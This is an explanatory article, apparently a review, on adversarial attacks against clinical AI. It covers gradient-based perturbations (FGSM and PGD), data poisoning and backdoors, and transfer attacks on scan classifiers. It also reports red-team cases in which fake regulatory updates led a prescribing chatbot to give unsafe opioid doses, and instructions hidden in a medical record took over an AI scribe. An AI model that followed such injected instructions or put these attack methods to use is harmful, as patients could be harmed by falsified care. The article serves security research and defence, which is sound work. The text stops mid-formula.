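# Adversarial manipulation of medical imaging and clinical prediction models over time

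## What is an adversarial attack on a clinical model, and who could carry one out?

A clinical prediction model is software that uses a patient's data to make an estimate relevant to their care, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or that someone on a ward will develop sepsis. Developers train most of these models on thousands of past scans or records labelled with the correct answers, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches the labels. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of the first image-reading system that diagnoses without a clinician's input, a detector of diabetic eye disease. By 2026 AI systems were also writing up consultations and, in a pilot in Utah, renewing prescriptions.

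An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, training data or stored memory, made to cause a wrong output. The perturbation is the difference between the original input and the manipulated one, and it can be too small to see. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier rated benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers shifted the pixels by tiny, calculated amounts, the same classifier rated the mole malignant with 100% confidence. Camera noise would almost never produce that pattern by chance. A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary patients and still fail on inputs designed to defeat it, so good results in a clinical validation study are little evidence that it would withstand an attack.

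### The path of a scan

When a hospital takes a chest X-ray, the machine's software writes an image file and sends it to the hospital's image archive, known as the PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Other software sends a copy from the archive to the model, sometimes through a shared platform. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes one such platform. Hospital trusts submit images from their local systems, the platform forwards each image to the product that suits the body part and type of scan, and the product returns an interpreted image to the platform. A clinician then reads the scan alongside the model's output and files a report in the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital history of visits, diagnoses, tests and treatments. Other models may use that record later.

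An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, and the step determines who is deceived. A patterned sticker on a camera lens changes the image before any file exists. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack for retinal cameras and notes that a digital fingerprint of the file at capture would not expose it. If a scan is changed inside the archive, both the clinician and the model receive the altered version. If it is changed on the link between the archive and the model, the radiologist sees an untouched scan next to a wrong result. An intruder could also rewrite the model's output on its way back, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

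Models that take live readings can also be attacked through the devices that supply them. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues examine medical systems in which a model receives data from several connected devices, and find that an attacker can use weaknesses in the devices and their communication channels to harm the patient through the model. Someone may also have altered the model's training data long before this patient came in for an X-ray.

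### Fooling the model and falsifying the evidence

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model at the time of use. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model's parameters are already faulty when the hospital installs it. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of an image.

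Content tampering changes the medical evidence itself. Mirsky and colleagues, for instance, added and removed tumours in CT scans. An evasion attack instead exploits a quirk of the model. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent radiologist would still reach the original diagnosis from the altered scan. If so, the attack works only on the model. If the tumour has been removed, the radiologist will go wrong too, and so would a flawless model. Making a model more robust therefore helps against evasion attacks but not against content tampering.

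The most extreme form of content tampering is fabricating the whole image. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study of such images. The study's leader, Mickael Tordjman, gave a fabricated fracture in a lawsuit as one possible use. Other changes can alter a classifier's answer without falsifying anything. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues mention that rotating a photograph of a mole to a particular angle can be enough. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, so it is hard to say at what point this becomes fraud.

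### How an attacker computes the change

An attacker who wants an invisible perturbation has to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The standard method uses a calculation from training. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, given the true label. Developers calculate how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjust the parameters to reduce it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, does the same calculation for the pixels, and adjusts them to increase the loss.

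The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. The method uses only the direction and changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same limit when it defines an adversarial example as an altered image that the model gets wrong and that lies within a distance ε of the original. Most studies measure that distance as the largest change to any single pixel.

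A toy model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total score s into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Some weights are positive and others are negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01. A healthy patient's image scores −1, which gives a 27% probability of disease.

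Now the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02, a change of about five levels on a screen with 256 grey levels. (This assumes that no pixel is too close to pure black or white to change by that much.) Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 on average, but together the 10,000 changes raise it by 2, from −1 to +1. The probability of disease goes from 27% to 73%.

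Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If all the weights have the same absolute size and a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as under the attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, because they behave almost linearly over short distances despite their complexity. Dong and colleagues also describe a later explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who hold that models learn patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people cannot see, and that perturbations alter those patterns. The two accounts are compatible. The second is more worrying for medicine because it suggests that part of a model's accuracy may depend on features that an attacker can change without being noticed.

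In the toy model one step does all the damage possible, because the weights never change. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the image shifts, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. The repeated version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop in a more general form, usually begun from a random point within the limit:

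xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π means pulling the result back within the limit. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes PGD as the most common algorithm for finding perturbations under this kind of limit. In their 2018 experiments, Finlayson and colleagues ran it for 20 steps with a limit of 0.02, the same number as in the toy example.

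### What the attacker knows, and how researchers measure the damage

All of this requires the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. Researchers call a setting white-box if the attacker has the parameters and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means creating the perturbation on their own model, called the surrogate, and then using it against the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Transfer attacks may be easier in medicine than in most fields. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all the successful published medical image models started from one of a few publicly available networks, which developers then adjusted to the clinical task.

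"Black-box" attacks vary widely in difficulty, though. In that 2018 study, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target and differed only in its training run. An outsider attacking a commercial product without knowing its design or how it resizes and filters images would have a harder job.

Most studies use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to report how much an attack harms a model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) explain in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that the AUC summarises performance at every possible cut-off between a positive and a negative result. Researchers therefore don't have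 to choose a cut-off to calculate it. The paper adds that the AUC can make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare.

An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones, and at 0 every sick patient scores lower than every healthy one. Such values rarely occur by accident but are common under attack. The collapsed-lung classifier that Finlayson and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.937 on clean X-rays, 0.000 under a white-box PGD attack and 0.014 under a transfer attack. Values near zero mean that the attack pushed the model's scores for sick patients towards "healthy" and its scores for healthy patients towards "sick". If the perturbations had only hidden the relevant information, the AUC would have moved towards 0.5.

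These figures come from tests in which the researchers attacked every image. Someone who altered ten scans a year would barely change a hospital's overall AUC, so routine accuracy checks could easily miss the attack.

### Motives and access

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues begin their 2019 article with financial motives, particularly in American health insurance, where insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims and where fraud is, by their figure, a $250 billion industry. Suppose an insurer runs a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for the mole's removal. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer begins to check that the picture belongs to the right patient, the dermatologist could perturb the genuine photograph instead. This requires no break-in, because the dermatologist takes the picture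 and sends the file, but it does require some knowledge of the classifier or a good surrogate for it. The fraud would be very hard to prove if the dermatologist chose borderline moles, on which specialists disagree anyway.

If a regulator lets a company testing a drug use an algorithm to measure the outcome from scans or wearable sensors before and after treatment, the company could perturb only the post-treatment data. It would need custody of the files between capture and analysis, which trial sponsors or their contractors may well have. The sums at stake are large. The 2018 paper cites median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a new cancer drug four years after approval.

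Insurers could also be attackers. In another scenario from Finlayson and colleagues, an insurer must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, so it perturbs mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. The insurer would need access to each image after it leaves the clinic and before the model scores it. An eye doctor who wanted the opposite result could use the sticker on the lens, which requires only physical access to the camera.

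Some attackers may have sympathetic motives. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, but expects an insurer's risk model to reject the prescription. To get approval, the doctor types particular phrases or billing codes into the record. Ordinary permission to write in the EHR would be enough to do this, although finding phrases that work would take many attempts or a copy of the model.

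A different group of people is well placed to carry out data poisoning. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, all of whom add to hospital data as part of their jobs. The paper considers goals such as sabotaging an institution, harming a particular group of patients and damaging a competitor. Language models are open to attack by still more people, because anyone who can type to a chatbot or send a clinic a document can supply the model's input. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and care providers among those who might exploit this.

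Most potential attackers are insiders who already handle the data legitimately, which makes these scenarios more plausible than ones that begin with a hacker. But insiders may not need adversarial attacks, because easier methods exist. Finlayson and colleagues point to upcoding, the widespread practice of billing for a more expensive service than the one delivered. They also cite a medical society's advice to bill for the component conditions of metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject the code for the syndrome itself in these patients. They read these practices as evidence that the incentive for adversarial attacks already exists, but the practices are also evidence that people with that incentive can get what they want without such attacks. That would change only if insurers and regulators let models make decisions that the choice of billing code cannot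 influence.

### Has it happened?

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. As of December 2026, the research literature and the press appear to contain no confirmed case of a malicious attack on a deployed clinical model. Regulators' files and incident databases may hold cases that neither has covered. A successful attack would look much like an ordinary misreading, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Abtahi and colleagues label their scenarios as projections, and Karolinska Institutet (2026) repeated in a Q&A about the work that the scenario of staged patient visits poisoning a hospital's records was hypothetical.

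Security researchers have manipulated live medical products. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (March 2026) described how the firm Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. The chatbot then gave three times the usual OxyContin dose as standard and classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard did not test the version that operates in Utah. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text in one session does not authorise a prescription or affect other users, and that the pilot excludes controlled substances. His response addresses the OxyContin result but is less convincing for the ordinary medicines that the pilot does renew, where safety depends on eligibility rules and protocol checks outside the chatbot.

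HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) examines an AI scribe, a tool that writes up consultations, used for more than two million patients a week. The researchers found that instructions hidden in an imported medical record could take control of the model, an attack called prompt injection. The instructions could also expose passwords and transcripts through a faulty document service. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, does not name the product, so outsiders cannot check its account. It reports no malicious use.

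AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) claims that a real attack on a diagnostic model took place at an NHS trust in the east of England, involving between 340 and 400 perturbed chest X-rays over six weeks. The page is anonymous and names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no other outlet seems to have carried the story. The details are also hard to reconcile, since the perturbation supposedly pushed the model towards confident negative results, yet an unusual number of middling scores supposedly raised the alarm. Invented breach reports do circulate, and CyberScoop describes one, made up entirely by a language model, that was convincing enough for a reporter to ask the company for comment. The NHS story does not belong in the record of incidents unless a trust or a regulator confirms it.

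Ordinary cybercrime against health services, by contrast, is well documented. *Data security incident at NHS in Bedfordshire* (Burke, 2026) reproduces a hospital trust's statement that criminals extracted files in a ransomware attack on a supplier in June 2024. East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust's *Synnovis data incident* reports that thieves took names, dates of birth and codes for requested tests, but no test results, in an attack on another trust's data. Ransomware locks files and theft copies them, and neither changes a model's output for a patient, though an intruder who can copy images from an archive may also be able to alter them there.

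Fraudsters can also use AI to forge paperwork that deceives insurers, without exploiting a diagnostic model. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* describes schemes such as generating records of procedures that never took place. According to the article, an executive at the insurer Highmark said in 2026 that the industry was starting to see fraud carried out with AI, while the hospital group UPMC had not seen a significant number of attempts.

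### Where time comes in

Most research on adversarial attacks considers one image and one answer. Clinical care runs over months and years, which changes the problem in three ways.

A longitudinal model takes input from several points in a patient's history, such as a current and a prior exam, or years of visits in the EHR. This gives an attacker more data to alter, including old scans that nobody plans to examine closely again. For example, a drug company that perturbs only post-treatment images exploits the model's comparison of scans from before and after treatment.

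People also act on a model's output, and their actions can change its later inputs. For example, a patient may take insulin based on a model's blood glucose forecast, which changes the next reading the model receives. An early error in that loop may fade or grow. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*, a 2026 simulation of linked administrative AI systems in primary care with 1,000 synthetic patients, hints that repetition can matter, although it did not model treatment. Of the attacks it tried, only a slow one, with changes of 1% over 100 feedback cycles, crossed the threshold for clinical relevance.

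Finally, tampering can have lasting effects. A poisoned model keeps its fault until someone retrains or replaces it, and a false entry in a record stays there for the next reader. In the Doctronic test, most of the manipulations ended with the session, but SC Media reported that the altered OxyContin dose could pass into a clinical note for a human clinician to approve. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting poisoned training data would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and longer where several institutions train a model together. This is their judgement, based on earlier security research and how hospitals work, because there is no known case to measure.

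## How far can a small change to a single scan alter a diagnosis?

In laboratory tests, a change too small to see can reverse a model's answer on every image. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations in medicine, using three classifiers of a kind then common in published research. Each started as ResNet-50, a network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained one copy to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and a third to find melanoma in photographs of moles. The table gives the share of test images each classifier got right.

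| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible perturbation, transfer attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer attack | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

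Projected gradient descent (PGD) produced the invisible perturbations, changing each pixel by at most 0.02. The models misclassified the white-box images, which were made with full access to the model under attack, with an average confidence of 100%. Their average confidence on unaltered images was 90% to 96%. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a clinician would therefore have missed these errors.

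The adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the image. The researchers optimised it across the whole training set, at random positions, angles and sizes, so that one pattern would work on any patient. For comparison, they pasted in pieces of real medical images that the model had classified with high confidence. These ordinary patches lowered the chest X-ray model's accuracy only a little, but they cut its AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. The adversarial patches cut the AUC to almost zero.

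### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) argued that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. They attacked ResNet-50 models for retinal, chest and skin images, with full knowledge of the parameters, and counted any wrong answer as a success. They tested limits on the change to each pixel from 0.2/255 to 5/255, where 1/255 is one grey level in an ordinary digital image. At a limit of 1/255, projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced accuracy to 0% for the retinal and chest models and 0.43% for the skin model. They wrote that attacks on everyday photographs often require more than 8/255.

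Their two explanations both concern how steeply the loss rises as the pixels change. For a small perturbation in the worst direction,

rise in loss ≈ ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the pixels. The larger the sum, the smaller the ε that an attacker needs. The first explanation is that medical images are full of biological texture, which makes the model sensitive to large areas that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. More pixels then contribute to the sum. Ma and colleagues supported this with maps of the sensitive regions in several images, but conceded that some photographs have complex textures too.

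The researchers give more weight to the second explanation, that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, and a yes-or-no question about a retina requires far less capacity. They found that its middle layers formed only simple patterns from medical images. An oversized network can fit its training images so that the loss is low on each one but rises sharply when the image changes slightly. When the researchers plotted the loss around individual images, the slopes were much steeper for medical images than for photographs.

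Training smaller networks on the same scans would directly test whether they resist attacks better, but every classifier in the study was a ResNet-50. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. When there are only two possible diagnoses, an attack succeeds by causing any error.

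The chest X-ray model was a weak one to begin with, too. It got 94% of unaltered images right but had an AUC of only 0.61, which suggests that it owed much of its accuracy to calling most patients healthy. Its collapse under attack is poor evidence about a product that works well. (Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could spot these perturbations, at least when the attacker made no attempt to evade them.)

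In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) objected to how the field measured vulnerability. They wrote that, "contrary to previous claims", the robustness of these models is hard to evaluate, and that results depend on the dataset, the network and the measure. Of the 16 earlier papers they reviewed, all relied on a single collection of X-rays, nine reduced diagnosis to a choice between two answers, and only five considered an attacker with incomplete knowledge.

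For their own experiments, the researchers used models that score 18 possible findings, since a real chest X-ray often shows several at once. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 25 steps with a limit of 1/255 and checked how often the model's top-ranked finding was still correct. When the attack used full knowledge of the target, a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was correct on 13.8% of attacked NIH images. The same model's accuracy differed tenfold between two other public collections, from 3.3% on attacked PadChest images to 34.4% on attacked CheXpert images.

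The team also tested a more harmful kind of error. Confusing two findings that rarely occur together may matter more than confusing two that often do. When the attack pushed the NIH model towards findings that rarely accompany the true one, the share of correct answers on NIH images fell from 13.8% to 2.7%.

Ghamizi and colleagues call some of their models resilient, but even the best of these figures means failure on about two-thirds of the images. Their results tables omit the same score for unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the failure the attack caused. Unexpectedly, the share of correct top findings rose slightly as they allowed larger perturbations. They suspected that 25 steps were too few, but a low score before any attack could also have contributed.

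The two teams seem to disagree about how the number of possible diagnoses affected vulnerability in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Ghamizi and colleagues report that vulnerability fell as the number grew, but in the original data it rose. With a perturbation limit of 0.3/255, the one-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

### What the attacker has in common with the target

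A different reply to Ma and colleagues is that a white-box test is the wrong test to use. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who can neither see the target model's parameters nor send it test images. They prepared perturbations on a surrogate model and varied what the surrogate had in common with the target. They tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays and cancer spread in lymph node slides.

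The researchers limited brightness changes to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. These changes were nearly invisible in the retinal and lymph node images but faintly visible in the X-rays. The lead researchers judged this themselves by comparing images side by side, and they recommended a blinded study with medical experts. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled each perturbation's pixels. The shuffled version had almost no effect on the AUC, so the damage came from the pattern rather than the amount of noise.

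Shared pretraining made the largest difference in the retinal tests. Pretraining here means starting from a network that has already learned from ImageNet instead of from random parameters. With the same architecture and training data, the results were:

| Retinal target | Surrogate | AUC before attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.86 | 0.44 |
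| Pretrained | Random start | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Even when the two pretrained models had different architectures, the AUC fell to 0.24. The effect was weaker for chest X-rays, where the AUC under attack was 0.31 for pretrained pairs and 0.48 for randomly initialized pairs. For lymph node slides it reversed, with an AUC of 0.61 for pretrained pairs and 0.41 for randomly initialized ones. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on these slides, and Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the two facts are connected, because a model that benefits from ImageNet pretraining keeps more of what it learned there. Two such models separate sick from healthy in similar ways, so a perturbation that changes one model's diagnosis tends to change the other's.

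The transfer attacks of 2018 worked so well partly because the surrogate shared the target's pretraining as well as its architecture.

Attacks were less effective when the surrogate, the model used to create them, was trained on different data from the target. When both retinal models started from random weights and had the same architecture, the target's AUC under attack was 0.44 if the surrogate was trained on the same patients, 0.56 if it was trained on other patients from the same collection, and 0.75 if it was trained on half as many of those other patients. When the architecture also differed, the AUC was 0.80, not far below the unattacked model's 0.86.

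The retinal results show that training on private data does not by itself make a hospital safe. In one test, the target model was trained on only about 3,900 images, and the surrogate model used to craft the attack was trained on about 39,000 images of other patients. When both models were pretrained, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 if they had the same architecture and to 0.45 if they had different ones. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to an outsider attacking a real product, although both sets of images came from one collection.

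Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep design details confidential and consider avoiding standard networks and public pretraining. Without pretraining, however, the retinal model trained on the larger dataset performed worse on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.94. Developers who skip pretraining would therefore be accepting more errors in routine use to guard against an attack that may never happen.

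The black-box results weaken Ma and colleagues' claim that medical models are easier to attack than models for photographs. Perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect, and they became visible sooner in some types of image than in others. A scan that needs less change to fool a model may also show that change more clearly. Medical models fail under tiny perturbations when the attacker has the parameters, but nobody has yet shown with a fair comparison that they are easier to attack.

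### Why a success rate can mislead

Many studies sum up an attack by its success rate, the share of altered images that the model gets wrong. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that two attacks can have the same success rate even though one is invisible and the other covers the scan in obvious noise. They therefore report three further measures. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the typical change in decibels:

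PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. If every pixel moves by 2 levels, the PSNR is 42 decibels, and if every pixel moves by 32 levels it is 18. Lower values mean more distortion.

The team tested seven networks on tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays, using seven attacks and perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Across 3,500 combinations, the success rate was almost unrelated to image quality, with a correlation of −0.11 with SSIM. PSNR and L2 distance ranked the attacks in exactly opposite orders, which follows from their definitions when images are the same size.

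Some attackers had the target's parameters, while others had only a surrogate from the same family of networks. Four of the networks were convolutional, which examine an image through small sliding filters. The other three were vision transformers, which divide the image into tiles and relate each tile to all the others. Attacks built on a surrogate succeeded 91% to 93% of the time between any two of the transformers. They succeeded 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks, of which ResNet-50 was the hardest target. The researchers did not test transfer between the two families.

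Combining several surrogates raised the average success rate of transfer attacks from about 81% to 92%. But as Curl and colleagues describe it, the combination includes every network in the family. That would include the target itself, so the attack would not really be black-box.

The larger problem is that the researchers used networks trained only on ImageNet, with no further training on medical images, and report no accuracy on unaltered scans. Random guessing among the nine tissue types in one dataset would be wrong 89% of the time, and this definition of success would count all of those errors as successful attacks. That could also explain the study's most surprising result, that the success rate of transfer attacks on convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the limit grew sixteenfold.

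The figures therefore do not measure the chance of fooling a working diagnostic model, and the apparent weakness of transformers needs to be tested on models that can do the task. Curl and colleagues are still right that a success rate alone is misleading. Their study gives another reason, because the rate means little without the model's error rate before the attack.

### Would the altered scan survive normal storage and processing?

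In all these experiments, the images reach the network exactly as the attacker left them, an assumption that Bortsova and colleagues state explicitly. None of the five teams reports saving the altered images in a hospital format, compressing them or passing them through a commercial product's preparation steps. Whether an attack would survive these steps depends partly on the size of its changes, so the table converts each limit into grey levels on the usual scale of 256. Where it gives two figures, the smaller applies if the researchers set their limit on a scale from −1 to 1 and the larger if the scale ran from 0 to 1.

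| Study | What the attacker knows | Largest change to a pixel | After rounding to whole grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, invisible attack | Parameters, or a closely matched surrogate | 2.5 or 5 levels | Most should remain |
| Ma and colleagues | Parameters | 0.1 to 2.5, or 0.2 to 5 levels | The smallest vanish |
| Ghamizi and colleagues, main tests | Parameters, or a surrogate | 0.5 or 1 level | Uncertain |
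| Bortsova and colleagues | Surrogate only | 2.5 levels | Most should remain |
| Curl and colleagues | Parameters, or a surrogate from the same family | 1 to 16, or 2 to 32 levels | Most should remain |

Rounding matters most for the results of Ma and colleagues. PGD, limited to changes of 0.3/255 per pixel, reduced the accuracy of their two-class chest X-ray model to 0.56%. But saving the image with 256 grey levels removes the attack, because a pixel that moves by 0.3 of a level rounds back to its original value. Many hospital X-ray files record 4,096 levels or more, where the same change amounts to about five levels and would survive rounding.

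The effects of compression and resizing are harder to predict. JPEG compression, which is common for photographs of skin and retinas, discards some of the fine detail that contains these perturbations. Most networks take a much smaller image than the scanner produces; Ma and colleagues, for example, used images of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who alters the full-size scan has to find a pattern that still works after the product shrinks the image.

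Attackers who know the processing steps can include them in their calculation. Finlayson and colleagues similarly optimised their patch over random positions, angles and sizes. A large, bold pattern is also more likely to survive compression than a faint one. Without storage tests, the real success rates are unknown, but hospitals can't assume that ordinary processing would protect them.

### False structures in MRI scans

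Classifiers are not the only weak point, because a neural network may also have helped to make the image. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record pixels. It measures spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the body, and software turns these into a picture. A full set of measurements would take hours, so scanners collect only some of them:

y = Φx + e

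Here x is the true image, Φ is the measurement process, e is noise and y is the data collected. Since y holds fewer numbers than x, many different images fit the same data. A reconstruction network produces one that looks plausible given the scans it was trained on, and it can add or remove anatomy.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make two reconstruction networks, UNet and VarNet, add false details to images. They used public brain and knee scans and had full knowledge of the networks' parameters. For each scan, they drew a short white line in the middle of the normal reconstruction. They then ran a 150-step search for a change to the raw data that would make the network produce the same line without altering the rest of the image.

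No raw value changed by more than 0.000001. This number cannot be compared with the pixel limits above because raw scanner data uses different units. The researchers got a better measure of the change by converting the data into pictures without a network. The altered and original pictures differed by only 1% to 2% on a normalised error scale. After reconstruction with the networks, the average error was 10% for VarNet's brain scans and 76% for UNet's.

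The changes often spread well beyond the intended line. In the researchers' examples, knee joints change shape and brains gain grooves that do not exist. They considered these distortions realistic enough to mislead an expert, but no radiologists took part. The researchers also do not report how often a convincing false structure appeared. They treat the near-zero final values of their search objective as a sign of success. Such values should mean that the rest of the picture stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 76%. The values may look so small because the raw data is measured in tiny units.

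The researchers then tested whether a hospital could catch the attack by also reconstructing the same data with a conventional algorithm and comparing the two images. They scored the match with PSNR, SSIM and a normalised error. The scores for attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack had not been designed to evade this check.

Storage is less of an obstacle to an attack on image reconstruction than to an attack on a classifier, because the perturbation has to last only until the network builds the image. The researchers did not test whether it would survive a real scanner's processing. Once the image is built, the false structure is part of the scan, and the archive will keep it like any other feature. The radiologist sees it too, so the attack on the model has the effect of content tampering. Access would be difficult, however, because reconstruction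 usually takes place on the scanner's own computer. The attacker would have to reach the raw data there and also obtain the network's parameters.

An intruder who can already alter finished images can edit their medical content directly instead of adding a faint perturbation. Researchers have inserted and removed cancers in mammograms, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) applies text-guided image generation to attacks on X-rays. In 2020 Bortsova and colleagues considered such edits less likely than faint perturbations because realistic edits were hard to make. Fabricated X-rays have since fooled radiologists, which weakens that argument.

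Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause false structures, but their experiment does not show this. They searched for each perturbation deliberately, and random noise would seldom match one. Reconstruction networks do make such mistakes without an attacker, however. In a 2020 reconstruction challenge, one network added a groove to a patient's brain. A false structure in an MRI scan would therefore not, by itself, be a sign of tampering.

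## What happens when the model compares a scan with the patient's earlier scans?

Radiologists routinely compare a new mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, with the patient's earlier ones. A dense patch that has looked the same for years is usually less worrying than one that was absent at the last exam. Longitudinal models make this comparison in software, and there is good evidence that change over time is informative. The ASCO Post's *Changes in AI mammogram risk scores over time may help to predict future breast cancer* describes a study in which an AI system gave risk scores to successive screening mammograms from 54,014 women, 817 of them with cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer*, the women who developed cancer had a median score of 2.1 six years before diagnosis and 6.6 at their last exam before it. In the other women,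 the median went from 1.8 to 2.2, so the later rise separated the two groups much better than the early scores did.

Commercial products have begun to compare scans too. The model in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new scan with the patient's earlier ones as soon as the case opens and describes what has changed. In one of the report's examples, a patient on the second day of antibiotics has worsening lung shadows. Two of the four models tested describe the change correctly. A third misses a large pocket of fluid and reports catheters that are not there, although nobody had tampered with the images.

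Comparing scans could make an attack harder or easier. If an attacker alters only the current exam, the unaltered earlier exam might keep the model's answer from changing much. But the answer also depends on the apparent change between the two exams, which the attacker can make larger or smaller. *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments on such a model.

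### How the attacked model uses the prior exam

The researchers used mammograms from 590 women, each with a current exam and one from about a year earlier. At the current exam, 293 women had biopsy-confirmed cancer and 297 had no cancer. All the earlier exams were normal, so comparing the two shows how much a breast has changed from its healthy state.

The target model first passes both images through a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which turns each image into a long list of numbers called features. Write these as z_prior and z_cur. The model subtracts one list from the other:

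d = z_prior − z_cur

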